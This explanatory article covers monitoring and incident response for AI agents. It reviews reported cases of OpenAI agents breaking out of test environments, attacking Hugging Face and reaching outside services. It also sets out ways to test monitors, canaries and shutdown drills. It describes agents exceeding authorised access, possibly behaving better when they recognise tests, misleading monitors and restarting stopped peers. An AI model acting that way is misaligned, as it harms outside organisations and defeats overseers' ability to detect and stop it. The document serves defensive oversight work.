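OpenAI's main explanation is that its usual monitors were not running. Before the incident, the company already used *chain-of-thought monitors*, which examine a model's written reasoning along with its actions. They covered many of its most advanced training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations, so their quality made no difference. The need to measure the models' full abilities doesn't explain this gap very well, since a monitor that only watches and alerts staff doesn't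 limit what a model can do.

In October, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with its current monitors in place. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that, according to the company, these monitors would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI believes this would have left time to intervene.

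The claim is plausible because the agents were often frank. One wrote of the plan to attack Hugging Face, "This is arguably unauthorized." A monitor that reads the agents' reasoning ought to notice such statements. But OpenAI also says that it used what it learned from the investigation to improve its retrospective monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, and a monitor adjusted to an incident will naturally recognise that incident. Diario TI's *OpenAI* points out that nobody has published an independent validation.

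If "more than 30 hours" means close to 30, the alert would have come in time for Hugging Face but too late for a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Agents ran code in that customer's application at 08:30 on 9 July, about 44 hours before they first obtained credentials from Hugging Face's servers.

An earlier alert helps only if people act on it. OpenAI's staff received one on 27 June, investigated it competently and let the run continue. With the same beliefs about how agents normally behave in a hacking test, they might have reached the same conclusion on 9 July.

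Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially none of the models' or employees' reasoning. The accompanying post quotes the models at some length, which partly answers him. But it doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the run continue. They may have lacked information, a rule or the authority to stop a colleague's experiment, or felt pressure to finish it. Each would need a different fix, so the omission limits what other companies can learn from the case.

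Mowshowitz also thinks OpenAI sees the problem as mostly ordinary, and he disagrees. The agents' behaviour was new, but many of the faults that matter for a monitoring plan were ordinary mistakes that the wholesaler's finance department could also have made. One team didn't tell another, staff underestimated an alert, and a service went back into use before anyone understood what had happened to it.

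### The 30-minute promise and its first test

OpenAI has since promised a much faster response, aiming to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags a concern. For the most severe alerts, it pages responders at any hour and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page.

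Under the new rule, the run on 27 June would have stopped unless someone could show that the alert was false. It continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. If both half-hours hold, a pause would follow within about an hour, well under the 13 hours the agents needed at Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

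Within a month of the promise, on Sunday 20 September, an agent in a training run contacted a public chatbot from an environment that should have been cut off from the internet. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a monitor detected this after about 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run stopped only after about two and a half hours. Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות*, which relies on reporting by Fortune, adds that an automatic mechanism for halting the run failed, so engineers had to stop it by hand.

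In this case detection and reading worked very well, but containment took two and a half hours, about five times the half-hour allowed for a decision. The Tribune's account of OpenAI's October statement includes the 15 minutes and the three minutes but omits the containment time, so a reader who saw only that account would think the plan had passed. The wholesaler's plan had the same weakness, with most of the delay coming after the alert.

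Mediafax also reports that OpenAI found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and that its monitors had not given all of them the expected severity. It adds that in some cases, the agent's failure to get the information it wanted was taken as a sign that it hadn't got out, even though its request had left the closed environment. A severity scale should therefore depend on which boundary the agent crossed, whether or not it gained anything.

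The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) responded faster to a similar event, in which an OpenAI model used real accounts and services outside the boundary of one of the institute's tests. OpenAI reports that security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and that the institute stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within roughly an hour. That hour starts at detection, so it excludes the time the activity went unnoticed, but it shows that an organisation can stop a test of this kind in about an hour once it decides to.

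### Noticing late and telling late

Press reports often give only the total time an organisation took to notice a failure and then tell those affected. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took nine days from the first command to recognise the agents as its own and told the victim the same day, so nearly all of the delay was in noticing.

An incident in Australia involved delays in both detection and disclosure. Mediafax reports that on 18 June an OpenAI agent looking for information on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian medical services portal. It opened public files and some private ones. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, during a review of its models' activity, and informed the Australian government after another 30 days, on 10 September. The Australian authorities said that the agent had not accessed individuals' personal data, and that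 the portal does not handle individual medical records or payments.

Better monitors could shorten the 54 days but not the 30. A company might have good reasons for part of such a delay, since it has to establish what happened and a wrong first statement can cause needless alarm. But it can still send a short preliminary warning on the first day and the details later. Outsiders can't start their own response without that warning. If the portal had kept its logs for the industry's usual 90 days, the entries of 18 June would have been six days from deletion when the government heard about them.

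In another case, the public learned of the failure from outsiders. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* describes how OpenAI's agents turned a German wiki into a message board in May. Two researchers unconnected to OpenAI found 15,000 edits there by searching the internet. According to the article, OpenAI already knew about the incident and had declined to disclose it, which its author sees as part of a pattern of publishing categories of risk but withholding individual cases. Mediafax reports that OpenAI notified dozens of affected organisations, which is evidence against a general pattern of withholding, although those notices would not have helped the wiki's administrators in May.

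Some delays occur after someone notices a failure, because the news stays inside the company. The sighting in late May is the clearest example. A plan should record when an employee first saw the failure, when someone with the authority to stop it found out, and when the people affected found out. If the plan has only one "detected" field, the company can enter whichever date looks best.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

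Automated systems failed in similar ways long before AI agents. On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital switched on new software for sending orders to the stock market. A technician had failed to copy it to one of eight servers, and old code on that server began sending orders without stopping. Within about 45 minutes, the firm made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost over 460 million dollars.

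The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, described the warnings in an October 2013 order. From about 08:01, before the market opened at 09:30, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that named the order-routing system and an error in it. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

Once trading began, people quickly noticed that something was wrong, but they didn't know what. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly. The old code then ran on those servers too, which made the loss grow faster.

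Knight therefore had 89 minutes in which one person reading an email could have prevented the loss, followed by 45 minutes in which even alert and capable staff could not keep up. OpenAI had weeks, and its staff did read some of the warnings. In these cases, the useful part of the time budget came before any visible damage, when the signals looked like routine technical trouble. A system as fast as Knight's also needs an automatic limit, such as a maximum value of orders per minute.

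### What hindsight does to these cases

All these warnings look clearer now than they did at the time. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had ended. Those who were told rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Readers of OpenAI's timeline also know the ending. The timeline lists only events chosen because they led to the break-in, and leaves out the thousands of odd but harmless things that agents did in the same weeks.

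A fair judgment of the on-call staff's response on 27 June depends on how many similar alerts they had rightly let pass before. Suppose they get 40 a year, one of which precedes a serious break-in, and stopping a run delays work by two days (illustrative figures). Stopping every time would then delay work by 80 days a year to prevent one break-in. That may well be worthwhile for a company that tests hacking skills, but the delay is a real drawback, and people overlook it once they know which alert mattered.

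A team can reduce the effect of hindsight by judging a past decision only against rules that someone could have written beforehand, and by counting how often each rule would have fired on ordinary days. The rule "Stop when an agent leaves its closed environment" passes this test fairly well, but "Stop when agents start planning to attack Hugging Face" fails because nobody would have thought of it in May. The team can also describe the alert of 27 June to colleagues who don't know the case, mix it with a few harmless ones and ask which they would act on. If most of them let the run continue, the criticism of OpenAI's staff should be milder, and the team has learned that its own staff might miss a similar alert.

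Published cases are also a biased sample. When a monitor catches a failure in its first minutes, there is usually nothing to disclose, so the public hears mainly about the plans that failed. UK AISI's response is a partial exception, and it became public only because the model had already touched outside systems. So these incidents can't show how often monitoring works. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA covers near-misses as well as control incidents, and if companies published more near-misses, outsiders would know more about the successes.

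The delays known so far, from a few minutes to 54 days, are also biased in the opposite direction. They leave out the longest delays because they exclude any failures that are still undiscovered. OpenAI found the Australian case only because it reviewed its models' past activity, and it expects that review to take several more months.

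## Checking the findings with live tests

Organisations hold tabletop exercises to improve their response to real events, but few researchers have checked whether the exercises work. Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues (2017), in *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?*, reviewed 86 studies of emergency exercises for health workers. Participants knew more about procedures afterwards and felt more confident, and their organisations often found gaps in their plans. Only a few studies looked at later work or a real emergency, so the reviewers couldn't tell whether the gains lasted or helped in practice.

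Later studies mostly measure the same things. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) examines 13 studies of tabletops about treating disaster victims before they reach hospital. It sorts outcomes with the Kirkpatrick model, which separates participants' reactions to training, what they learn, how they behave at work afterwards and the results for the organisation. Ten studies measured reactions and ten measured learning, but only two measured behaviour and three measured results. One of the two behaviour studies counted participants later becoming preparedness coordinators or training as simulation instructors as a change in behaviour. Only one of the 13 studies was a randomised trial.

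In *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) surveyed health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks in 2017, almost all of them to the Manchester Arena bombing in May. Two months before the bombing, the city's health services had held a one-day tabletop exercise and a live exercise with 187 simulated casualties. Of the 86 respondents, the 36 who had attended an exercise felt better prepared by their training than the other 50, but they didn't rate their own response significantly higher (4.06 against 3.94 on average). Five of the 13 people who attended the tabletop exercise (38%) said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 24 of the 28 who attended the live exercise (86%).

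The study calls its findings "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response. That seems too strong a description of volunteers' opinions of their own performance. The groups were also too small to compare the two kinds of exercise, especially as eight people had attended both. The interviews are more persuasive because they describe particular changes. One responder kept operating-theatre space for patients with head injuries, which they hadn't known to do before the exercise. Others had fixed simple problems in the weeks before the attack, so they could concentrate on supplying blood.

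A live exercise doesn't have to be elaborate. The one in Manchester used the Emergo Train System, a low-fidelity simulation. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025) reviewed such simulations in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)* and found that they can give many of the learning benefits of full-scale exercises at much lower cost.

The evidence from cybersecurity is thinner. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2024), in *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises*, screened 140 papers and found 14 relevant. Six of those evaluated the exercise itself, several by asking participants what they thought, and none reported using a specific research method. Most of the research concerned exercises with a fixed sequence of events, so there is little evidence about exercises in which an adversary player adapts.

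Exercises therefore seem useful for finding gaps and teaching people their roles. But these findings give a team no reason to think its monitors work better just because its members feel better prepared. The extra confidence could do harm if it leads the team to skip the checks.

### Which claims to test

After two repairs, the wholesaler's plan has passed only provisionally. The engineer has since added a rule that flags every changed account, including those in the supplier's own country. Each claim the pass depends on now needs a test. The table lists the tests roughly from least to most expensive. All figures for the wholesaler are illustrative.

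| Claim | Live test | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| "The log shows every change to the register" | Search old logs | 2 hours |
| "The new rule flags every changed account" | Replay a recording | 1 day |
| "The duty clerk reads marked alerts within four hours" | Insert test cases | 2 days |
| "We'd notice if the agent went through the register changing entries" | Place canaries | 3 days a year |
| "We can stop the agent, and the bank freezes payments within an hour" | Rehearse the stop | 4 days |

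It makes sense to start at the top and repair any fault before moving on, because timing the clerk's response is pointless if the monitor never sends her an alert.

### Searching old logs

The engineer defines the signal as an entry whose account number differs from the previous one, and searches the past 90 days for it. He first checks that the search finds a known change, such as a supplier's move to a new bank in September. If it misses that change, an empty result is not evidence that no other account numbers changed.

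He finds 180 changes, or two a day. At 15 minutes per alert, the new rule would take the clerk about half an hour a day, which the company can spare. The clerk then compares 20 of the changes with the suppliers' letters and phones those suppliers on numbers the agent can't edit.

The engineer should work on a read-only copy and retrieve only the fields he needs, since payment logs contain confidential data. The team also has to agree beforehand whom to call if he finds a real diversion, because they will then have an incident to handle.

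A successful search proves that the trace exists, that someone can find it and that the log goes back far enough to include it, but not that a monitor reads the log. Ninety days may also be too short. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model, according to TechRadar's contributor.

### Replaying a recorded failure

In a replay, the team feeds the current monitor the records of a past failure in their original order and notes when it raises an alert. The wholesaler has no such failure on record, so the engineer copies the register log and payment file from an ordinary Monday and changes five account numbers in the copy.

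He runs the copy with the old settings first. They should flag the foreign accounts and ignore the domestic ones, as the real check does. If they don't, he has to find out how the replay differs from the real system. He switches on the new rule only once the replay matches the real check. To measure the time to alert as well, he has to keep the real schedule, because a monitor that takes a minute to read a day's payments may not start until 06:00.

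The recording also has to be complete. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA recommends preserving rejected actions and tool calls where an investigation needs them, according to National Law Review. These can matter a great deal in a replay, because an agent may make several blocked attempts before one succeeds, and the first blocked attempt is then the earliest warning.

During the replay the agent stays switched off, and alerts go to a test inbox so that an automatic freeze can't hit a real supplier. Teams that run the agent again to see how it behaves with different controls should check the isolation themselves, for example by trying to reach the bank and a public website from the test machine. TechRadar's contributor describes Anthropic tests in which a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the machines connected to the live internet, although the models were told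 they were in an offline simulation.

If the monitor raises the alert, the team knows that this version of the monitor catches this recording. The result is weaker evidence if someone has adjusted the monitor to catch that recording, as with OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face break-in. The team can ask a colleague to prepare variants with different amounts, dates and suppliers that the person who adjusted the monitor hasn't seen.

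### Inserting harmless test cases

A replay doesn't test the people who would respond, so the team also puts an imitation of the failure into the live system and times each step until someone contains it.

The wholesaler creates a few fictitious suppliers and pays small invoices from them for several weeks so that the monitor doesn't treat them as new. Then a tester emails the agent a letter saying that one of the suppliers has a new bank account. The account belongs to the wholesaler, so if the agent changes the entry and pays the next invoice, the money never leaves the company. If the agent rejects the letter, the monitor hasn't been tested, so the tester enters the new account by hand.

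The keeper of evidence and the warehouse manager hold a list of the test payments. The clerk doesn't see it, and nothing marks a payment as a test anywhere that she, the monitor or the agent would look. She treats every alert as real and learns that a payment was a test only after she has called the bank. Otherwise she might assume that an odd payment was part of the test and let a real diversion through.

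The bank and the company's auditors have to know about the test in advance, since invented suppliers and forged letters look like fraud. The test should have a limit on the money involved and a deadline for removing the fictitious entries. If a company trains its own models, it should keep the test records out of the training data, because a model could learn to recognise them.

A pass shows that the whole chain worked for that kind of case at that hour. The team should therefore spread the cases over nights, weekends and at least one public holiday. It would learn little from 20 cases on Tuesday mornings, when the clerk is at her desk.

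### Placing and tripping canaries

Canaries, decoys that no legitimate task requires, can serve as both monitors and tests. The wholesaler adds invented suppliers to the register. These suppliers never send invoices or letters, and any change to their entries raises an alert.

The protection this gives depends on how the failure unfolds. Suppose 50 of the register's 5,000 entries are canaries. An agent that changes five entries at random has a 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5% chance of changing at least one canary. If it changes 300, the chance is about 95%. Canaries are therefore good at catching an agent that changes many entries indiscriminately. They do not help against a forged letter, because the letter names a real supplier.

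A decoy must not give access to real systems or money, so a fake key should open nothing and the payment system should refuse to pay a fake supplier. Staff also need to exclude harmless access, such as nightly backups, or the decoy will raise an alert every night. The decoy's name and description must not reveal that it is a decoy to an agent that reads the register.

If a canary triggers no alert, either nothing has touched it or it is broken. Once a month, a staff member changes one of the canary entries on purpose and checks that the alert reaches the duty clerk. A successful check shows that the alarm is connected, but not whether the agent would ever touch a canary.

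### Rehearsing the stop

The most disruptive test is a *stand-down drill*, which interrupts real work. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes how an organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped acting and can no longer access systems. The article points out that an order to stop is worth little if the agent can keep using its tools.

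The wholesaler chooses a Saturday, when it makes few payments. The duty clerk stops the agent by following the plan, without help from the engineer. An observer notes the time and then looks for the agent's last action in the bank's and the register's logs, which the agent doesn't write. The engineer then sends a harmless request with each of the agent's keys from another computer, and every request should fail. He repeats the check on Sunday, because a job that runs once a night wouldn't show up within the first hour. Meanwhile, the clerk asks the bank to freeze a test payment to the company's own account, and the observer times that too.

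Suppose the clerk gives the order to stop at 10:00 and the agent takes its last action at 10:02. At 10:40 the bank still accepts the agent's access token, which hasn't expired, so anyone with a copy could have sent payments for 40 minutes after the order. Most people would miss this because they would end the drill once the control panel showed the agent as stopped.

Before the drill, the team lists half-finished payments, agrees on how to restart and names someone who can pay urgent invoices by hand. It should practise on a copy of the system first if it has one. It also needs a rule for when to abandon the drill, for instance if an honest supplier's payment gets stuck.

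The drill measures how long it takes to end all the access the team knows about. It doesn't test keys that nobody has listed or an agent that is trying to avoid being stopped. Homeland Security News Wire adds that organisations must test agents in groups, because testing them one at a time can miss what they do together. For example, a second agent might notice that the first has stopped and restart it to finish a shared task.

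The article also argues that organisations should give agents no access to their systems until they are sure the agents will obey an order to stop. A few drills can't make them sure, but a company that can revoke an agent's access depends much less on the agent obeying.

### What 20 successes prove

Suppose the wholesaler inserts 20 test cases and the monitor catches all of them. It is tempting to conclude that the monitor misses nothing, but a monitor with a fairly high miss rate could easily have the same luck. If *m* is the true miss rate and the cases are independent, the chance of catching all *n* is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The usual 95% confidence limit is the value of *m* at which this chance falls to 5%:

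*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 cases, this gives 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%. The true miss rate may well be lower, but the test can't rule out that the monitor misses one diverted payment in seven. The next table gives the limit for other numbers of cases.

| Test cases | Limit on the miss rate if the monitor misses none | Limit if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 59 | just under 5% | 8% |
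| 299 | just under 1% | 1.6% |

To bring the limit below 5%, the team needs 59 cases with no misses, or 93 with one miss. Few companies will want to insert that many in a live system. They can test the monitor with a hundred altered records in a replay, which takes little more work than testing ten, and insert a few live cases to test the people. But the same formula applies to the people. If the clerk read all of 20 marked alerts within four hours, up to 14% of such alerts could still take longer.

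The formula also assumes that the test cases resemble the failures the company will face. If the tester sends 20 versions of the same letter with the same foreign account, the company has in effect tested one case. The old nightly check would have caught all 20 and still missed every fraud that used a domestic account. If 40% of past frauds used domestic accounts and the tester had drawn the 20 cases at random from all past frauds, the chance of getting only foreign accounts would have been 0.6²⁰, or about one in 27,000.

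When an engineer repairs a monitor that missed a case, the count has to start again with new cases, because the old ones show only that the repair works on the cases it was made for.

### Why imitations may be easier to catch

More test cases don't help if the real failure looks different from all of them. Imitations tend to be easier to catch than real failures, partly because the person who writes them usually knows the monitor. If the engineer is asked to imagine a suspicious payment, he will think of a changed account, because his rule checks for that. Imitations may also share features that real failures lack, such as round amounts or letters that all come from one mailbox. Failures that existing controls catch early rarely become serious, so the most damaging ones are often those that looked normal.

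Suppose the new rule catches 95% of the imitations. If 70% of real failures resemble the imitations and the rule catches only 20% of the rest, it catches 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2 ≈ 73% of real failures. Testing more imitations of the same kind wouldn't reveal the difference.

An AI agent can widen the gap. It may recognise a test and behave better than usual, or its output may mislead a monitor that reads it. Under the October guidance, operators should treat the outputs they monitor as if they may contain exploits aimed at the monitors, National Law Review reports. An imitation payment with a plain description doesn't test whether a monitor can be misled. The team can add a few cases with a note claiming that the supplier confirmed the change by phone, and see whether the monitor or the clerk accepts the claim.

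Simulated failures can be harder to catch than real ones, especially if the tester tries to make them so, and a monitor that misses them may do better on real failures. To check whether the test cases are recognizable as tests, the team can mix ten of them with ten genuine changes and ask a colleague who hasn't seen them to pick out the tests. If she finds nearly all ten, the monitor may be reacting to the same clues that she used.

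### Outside testers and checks before a restart

People who didn't build the monitor are likely to think of different failures than its builders. According to The Vanguard USA, the October guidance recommends that operators red-team their monitors with both humans and AI systems, and that independent external auditors and evaluators assess the operators' protocols for control, monitoring and incident detection. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in October 2026 and found its coverage incomplete. A small company may not be able to afford specialists, but it could ask its auditors or a friendly firm's IT staff to write ten test cases.

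Under the guidance, agents also must not be able to access or interfere with monitoring processes and logs. A team can test this by trying, from the agent's own account, to delete an entry from a copy of the log and to change the monitor's settings. Both attempts should fail and, ideally, raise an alert.

After an incident, the guidance calls for working monitors and shutdown mechanisms before any agent restarts. Operators also rebuild the system from verified versions of the model, its code and its tool settings, and confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident. They record the decision to restart and the remaining risk they accept, and resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with that risk.

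If the incident happened while a model was in training, recovery should not reinforce the behaviour that led to it or make later misbehaviour harder to detect. For example, a developer that simply penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving may teach the model to evade the monitor.

These practices are sensible, but there is little published evidence on how well they work. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that they draw on existing frameworks for cybersecurity incidents and on a NIST centre's experience of testing advanced models securely. In March, NIST (2026) summarised three workshops and a literature review on monitoring AI systems after deployment, and noted repeated calls for more guidance on methods. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to examine how monitoring and logging should change, and could update its log management guide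 as a result. Teams currently have to decide for themselves how many cases are enough.

### When to test again

Test results go out of date, usually because something in the system or the team has changed.

| Change | What may no longer be true | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The agent makes the kinds of mistake the monitor recognises | Replay with fresh recordings, then new test cases |
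| New tool or permission | The team knows the fastest course the failure could take | The time budget, the canaries and the stop rehearsal |
| Changed monitor or threshold | The miss rate and the number of false alarms | Replay of old and unseen cases |
| Staff turnover | Alerts get read and decisions made as quickly as before | A short tabletop, then test cases at night and at weekends |
| Near miss | The plan covers this course of events | Replay of the near miss, then the stop rehearsal |

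A company that rents its model may not hear about every update. The wholesaler can insert one test case a week and keep ten replays that run automatically. These tests can show that a monitor has stopped working altogether, though they won't measure the miss rate precisely.

In joint guidance, intelligence and cybersecurity agencies of the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK advise organisations to deploy agents incrementally and reassess them continuously against evolving threat models (Edwards, 2026, *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*). A wholesaler could let the agent pay small invoices first, then repeat the tests each time the wholesaler raises the limit.

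Some tests should be repeated on a schedule, because people forget even when nothing changes. England's National Health Service requires hospitals to hold a communication exercise every six months, a tabletop exercise every year and a major live exercise every three years. Skryabina and colleagues say the best frequency is unknown. One person who responded to the Manchester attack told them of panicking for the first few minutes, then finding an action card and working "like clockwork". The attack came two months after an exercise, and the responder wasn't sure the response would have gone as well after six. A payment team with a new clerk every year may need to practise more often than a hospital.

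The engineer should test a near miss within days, while the logs still exist and people remember what they saw. Suppose a supplier happens to phone about a letter it never sent, and the clerk corrects the entry before the agent pays. The company has lost nothing, so nobody is under pressure to investigate, but it now has a real record of the failure it fears most. The engineer can remove the phone call from the timeline, run the rest through the monitor and see when the alert would have come.
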